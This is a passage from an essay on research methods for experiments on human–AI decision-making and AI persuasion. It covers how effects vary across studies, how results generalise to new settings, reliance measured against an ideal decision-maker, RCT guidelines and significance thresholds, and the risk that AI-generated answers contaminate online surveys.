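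Failing to find a moderator is also weak evidence that none exists. The guidelines suggest considering equivalence tests when researchers expect little or no effect. These require researchers to state the smallest difference that would matter and show that the true difference is smaller. In the fuel tax experiment, the 95% interval for any difference between age groups extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, so the researchers couldn't have ruled out a difference of 3 points or more, whatever their estimate.

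### People, designs and analyses

*Heterogeneity in Effect Size Estimates* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024) separates the variation between studies of the same question into differences in population, design and analysis. It estimates population variation from 70 projects that each repeated one experiment in many laboratories, design variation from 11 projects that each tested one hypothesis with several designs, and analysis variation from 5 projects that each gave many analysts the same data. Differences between populations tended to matter relatively little, while designs and analyses mattered a lot. The paper advises caution because few projects covered designs and analyses, and the estimates are very uncertain.

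If this pattern holds for AI, running an identical experiment in many countries tests the least important kind of variation. Suppose that an effect varies by 0.05 standard deviations between populations, 0.15 between designs and 0.10 between analyses. If the three are independent, the total is

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.19$$

Researchers who used one design and one analysis in 30 countries would find a variation of only 0.05 and might conclude that the effect is almost universal.

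Differences between populations may well be larger in research on AI. Radiologists differ from crowdworkers more than students at one university differ from students at another, and the effect of chatbots on votes was about three times as large in Canada as in the United States. But much of the disagreement described so far comes from study design, such as whether people saw an algorithm's mistakes or could check an explanation.

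The choice of analysis can also change the result substantially. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots' lead over a campaign video roughly doubled after statistical adjustment. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but a campaign manager who needs its size would have to know which analysis is right.

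### Carrying a size or a sign to a new setting

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) separates methods for generalising the size of an effect from those for generalising its sign. To generalise the size, researchers can reweight the sample to resemble the population they care about. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the statement and 3.7 among those leaning towards it. A sample made up only of these two groups, in equal numbers, would show an average lead of 6.2 points. Reweighting it to match a population in which only a quarter were opposed would reduce the lead to about 5.0.

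Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, here by about as much as losing a fifth of the participants would. It also assumes that researchers have measured every characteristic that both changes the effect and differs between the sample and the population, and that the sample includes every relevant type of person. METR's second experiment can't be reweighted to represent programmers who refuse to work without AI, because none of them took part. To apply the result to another country or year, researchers must also assume that they have measured every feature of the new setting that changes the effect. Reweighting an American sample by age and party, for example, doesn't adjust for other differences between American and Canadian elections.

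To generalise only the sign of an effect, researchers can test several deliberately different versions of the experiment and count how many effects they can confidently call positive after correcting for the number of tests. Suppose a chatbot is tried on five kinds of issue, and the one-sided *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05 before correction. A simple test of whether at least *r* of *K* effects are positive multiplies the *r*th smallest *p*-value by (*K* − *r* + 1). This gives 0.06 for four effects and 0.03 for three, so at the 5% level the researchers can claim only that at least three are positive.

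We can claim that all the effects are positive if the one with the weakest evidence is convincing. The six effects on voting that Lin and colleagues measured in three countries easily meet this standard. The weakest evidence is for the Polish candidate Nawrocki, where the published interval implies a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.001.

Extending this to a seventh candidate also requires assuming that its effect lies within the range already observed. This assumption is much weaker than what reweighting requires, but it can still be false. Someone who tested highlighted paths through several kinds of hard maze might conclude that explanations reduce overreliance. But highlighted words in a beer review, unlike highlighted paths, don't let people check the answer, and Bansal and colleagues found that they had the opposite effect. Variations are therefore useful only if they include the conditions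 most likely to reverse the result.

### What the best possible user would have done

A method for generalising results is of limited use if studies measure different things under the same name. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* sorts its 22 studies into three competing views of appropriate reliance, two with ten studies each and one with two. It reports that interventions improved appropriate reliance in 7 studies, worsened it in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the results differ because the interventions work differently in different settings or partly because the studies define success differently.

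*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a common scale by comparing participants with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no scans, so one of them is right each time. The AI is right about 90% of 50 blurred scans and 30% of 50 sharp ones. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers. The best strategy is to follow the AI on the blurred scans and the doctor on the sharp ones, which would give 80.

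| Doctor's behaviour | AI followed | Right answers | Lost by following too often or too rarely | Lost by choosing the wrong scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on blurred scans only | 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Also follows it on 20 sharp scans | 70 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows it on 50 scans at random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Guo and colleagues call the first kind of loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that the person and the AI could gain by working together, which here is 20 scans. This makes the losses comparable across tasks with different amounts of room for improvement.

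The best doctor in the table still accepts 5 of the AI's 40 wrong answers and rejects 15 of its 60 right ones. By the usual definitions, that is 12.5% overreliance and 25% underreliance, but nobody with the same information could do better on average. Treating every case of overreliance as an avoidable mistake is therefore misleading.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even a rational decision-maker could barely have improved on always following the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. A failure to find synergy there is little evidence about people's ability to use advice.

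The second was the law school task from the study by Bansal and colleagues. People followed the AI more often than the best strategy would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. If so, making people generally more sceptical would hardly help, and an explanation would have to show them which answers to doubt. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that overreliance was why explanations didn't help.

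In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's immediately. The original study found no clear difference in performance between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who made their own prediction first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. The best attainable scores also differed between the groups, so similar raw scores didn't mean equally good use of the AI.

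These comparisons depend on estimating what an ideal user could have known. If every review or question is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right about any particular one. The main analysis therefore treats the actual outcomes as if they were the true probabilities, which gives the ideal user too much knowledge. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. The framework also assumes a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates and would be hard to apply to a long conversation.

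### Whether a task needs a best answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can't call a decision biased or flawed unless they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score their decisions, and have enough information to judge how likely each outcome is.

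Suppose an AI predicts whether flights will be delayed and is right 80% of the time, both for flights that are delayed and for flights that aren't. If half of all flights are delayed, its predictions of a delay are right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is delayed, they are right 31% of the time, and someone who only wants to be right should ignore them. Participants who don't know how common delays are can't tell whether to believe the AI when it predicts one. A researcher who counts every rejected correct warning as a mistake is therefore partly testing whether participants guessed how common delays are.

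Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of decisions with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and 3 of those 10 did so in only some conditions. Seven of the 39 scored the results by the same rule they used to pay participants. Another 14 paid everyone a fixed amount, so participants had no financial reason to aim for what the researchers measured.

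Real decisions rarely come with a scoring rule. A patient choosing a treatment doesn't know the exact odds, and two patients may reasonably want different things. An experiment that states everything precisely may therefore teach us about people's behaviour in a game and little about medicine. Hullman and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that people outside the laboratory have goals and beliefs, even if nobody has written them down. Participants in an unclear experiment have to guess what the researchers want, and they may all guess differently, so the experiment doesn't reproduce those goals.

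This answer is convincing about the word "bias", but a lot of research is still valid. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show, without defining the best decision, that AI made people more accurate. Researchers can also report how often people followed wrong advice, as long as they don't assume that following it was unreasonable. Or they can study what people in a profession are trying to achieve, then use those goals to score decisions in a later experiment.

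For the same reason, results from experts may not generalise. A radiologist knows that very few women at a routine screening have cancer. In a test set where half the women have cancer, the same radiologist will be too reluctant to diagnose it unless told how the set differs from ordinary work. This would look like poor judgement, though the same judgement might be excellent in a clinic.

Studies also often leave payment unexplained. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers that used crowdworkers to study decisions with AI. Only 47 mentioned both a basic payment and a bonus, and researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they chose. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied on AI less when right answers earned them more, so two studies of the same task can get different results because one paid better.

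### Planning many experiments together

*Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* (Almaatouq et al., 2024) argues that social scientists run too many isolated experiments that differ in too many ways to be compared. It proposes integrative experiment design, in which researchers first list the ways experiments on a question could differ, so that every possible experiment is a point in one space. They then run a sample of experiments from across this space and judge theories by how well they predict the results at points not yet tested.

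For reliance on AI, the features could include the AI's accuracy, the person's own accuracy, the reward for a right answer and the time needed to check the advice. With ten features and three levels of each, there are 59,049 possible experiments. Nobody could run them all, but 300 experiments with 50 people each would need 15,000 participants, fewer than some persuasion studies have used. Most of the individual results would be very imprecise, but together they could still show which features matter, because the researchers would choose the combinations. In existing meta-analyses, features such as task type and the AI's relative accuracy tend to vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate afterwards.

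The cost-benefit account of overreliance would be a good candidate for such a test. Its supporters would have to predict how much people will overrely at each new combination of reward, effort and accuracy, instead of explaining each result after seeing it.

Critics have questioned whether anyone can define the space of possible experiments. In a published commentary, Holleman and colleagues instead recommend representative design, which means sampling the situations people actually meet. Others argue that researchers need a theory to know which features to include. If 300 experiments had all left out feedback, for instance, researchers would have learned nothing about it from them. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that the first version of any space will be incomplete, and expect researchers to revise it.

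Representative design is better for estimating the average effect in a particular job, since most of the 59,049 combinations may never occur there. Integrative design is more useful for predicting what will happen when the job or the AI changes. Neither design can sample future AI systems. Researchers can vary accuracy from 60% to 95% today, but they can't include a feature that no system has yet.

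### Standards for trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines. It also recommends keeping the AI model version fixed during a trial and provides a template for stating results. The template names the population, task, AI system, comparison and period, and states that any wider claim needs more evidence.

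In METR's first experiment, run between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on large projects they knew well. Their tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%) when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025 than when they worked without AI. Any claim about other developers or later tools needs more evidence.

Keeping the model fixed during a trial makes it clear what the researchers tested. It also makes the trial less like ordinary use, where the developer may update the model at any time. A hospital that receives monthly updates might learn more from a trial that includes them, provided the researchers record the date and version of each update.

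The guidelines also recommend a threshold of *p* < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives can set a bad precedent in a new field. They allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for very large preregistered studies (more than 1,000 people per group). If one in ten hypotheses were true and studies detected 80% of the true ones, 36% of significant results would be false with a threshold of 0.05, compared with about 5% with 0.005. Studies using the stricter threshold would need about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a true effect.

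Several results described earlier would fail the stricter test. METR's interval for the 19% slowdown implies a *p*-value of about 0.03. The link between division of labour and synergy had a *p*-value of 0.031, and the gain from AI in naming birds had one of 0.048. The guidelines recommend grading such evidence by its strength rather than discarding it, which seems right for all three.

Lakens and colleagues (2018) argue in *Justify Your Alpha* that researchers should choose and defend a significance threshold for each study rather than use a uniform one. The harm done by false alarms and missed effects does vary between studies. In a trial of whether an AI system makes doctors miss cancers, failing to detect a real harm could be much worse than a false alarm. A threshold of 0.005 makes false alarms rarer but, unless the trial is enlarged, it also makes missed harms more common.

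A further objection is that thresholds distort the published estimates. Gelman warns in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes* that selecting results by statistical significance produces estimates that are too large and often in the wrong direction. This happens with any threshold, but a stricter one makes the exaggeration worse if studies stay the same size. If the true effect in the fuel tax experiment were 3 points, the average significant estimate would be 4.3 points with a threshold of 0.05 and 5.3 points with a threshold of 0.005.

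A stricter significance threshold also does little to solve the problem of generalisation. In the example where the chatbot had no average effect across issues, a test on one issue was significant 36% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, and would still be significant 19% of the time at 0.005. Testing ten issues and allowing for the variation between them would address the problem directly.

The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research, and that some teams will struggle to meet all the requirements.

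### Whether the participants are people

All these methods assume that the answers come from human participants. Someone taking an online survey can now have a language model write the answers, or set up an AI agent to complete the whole survey. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model on a text-summarising task. The study was small, and people have more reason to use AI for writing than for moving a slider. But Westwood (2025) built a survey-answering AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing them is no longer good evidence that a participant is human.

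If the experiment doesn't affect AI-generated answers, they dilute the measured effect. With 20% of such answers, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 8. But a language model might respond more strongly than people do. Wang and Hu's simulated participants ranged from rarely relying on advice to almost always relying on it, so we can't assume that the error goes in one direction. A larger sample from the same source wouldn't reduce this error, because it would contain the same share of AI answers.

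AI-generated survey answers are especially likely to distort comparisons over time. Suppose a chatbot shifts people's views by 10 points in both 2023 and 2027, but the share of survey answers that are generated by AI and unaffected by the persuasion rises from 5% to 25%. The measured effect would fall from 9.5 points to 7.5, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the public had become harder to persuade.

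Researchers can reduce the risk of AI-written answers by recording how participants move through the survey, checking their identity or running some sessions in person. In-person samples are expensive and usually small, but they can help check online results. If the same experiment gives similar results online and in a supervised room, AI answers are less likely to explain the online result. If the results differ, AI answers may not be the cause, because people who agree to come to a laboratory may differ from those who answer surveys at home.
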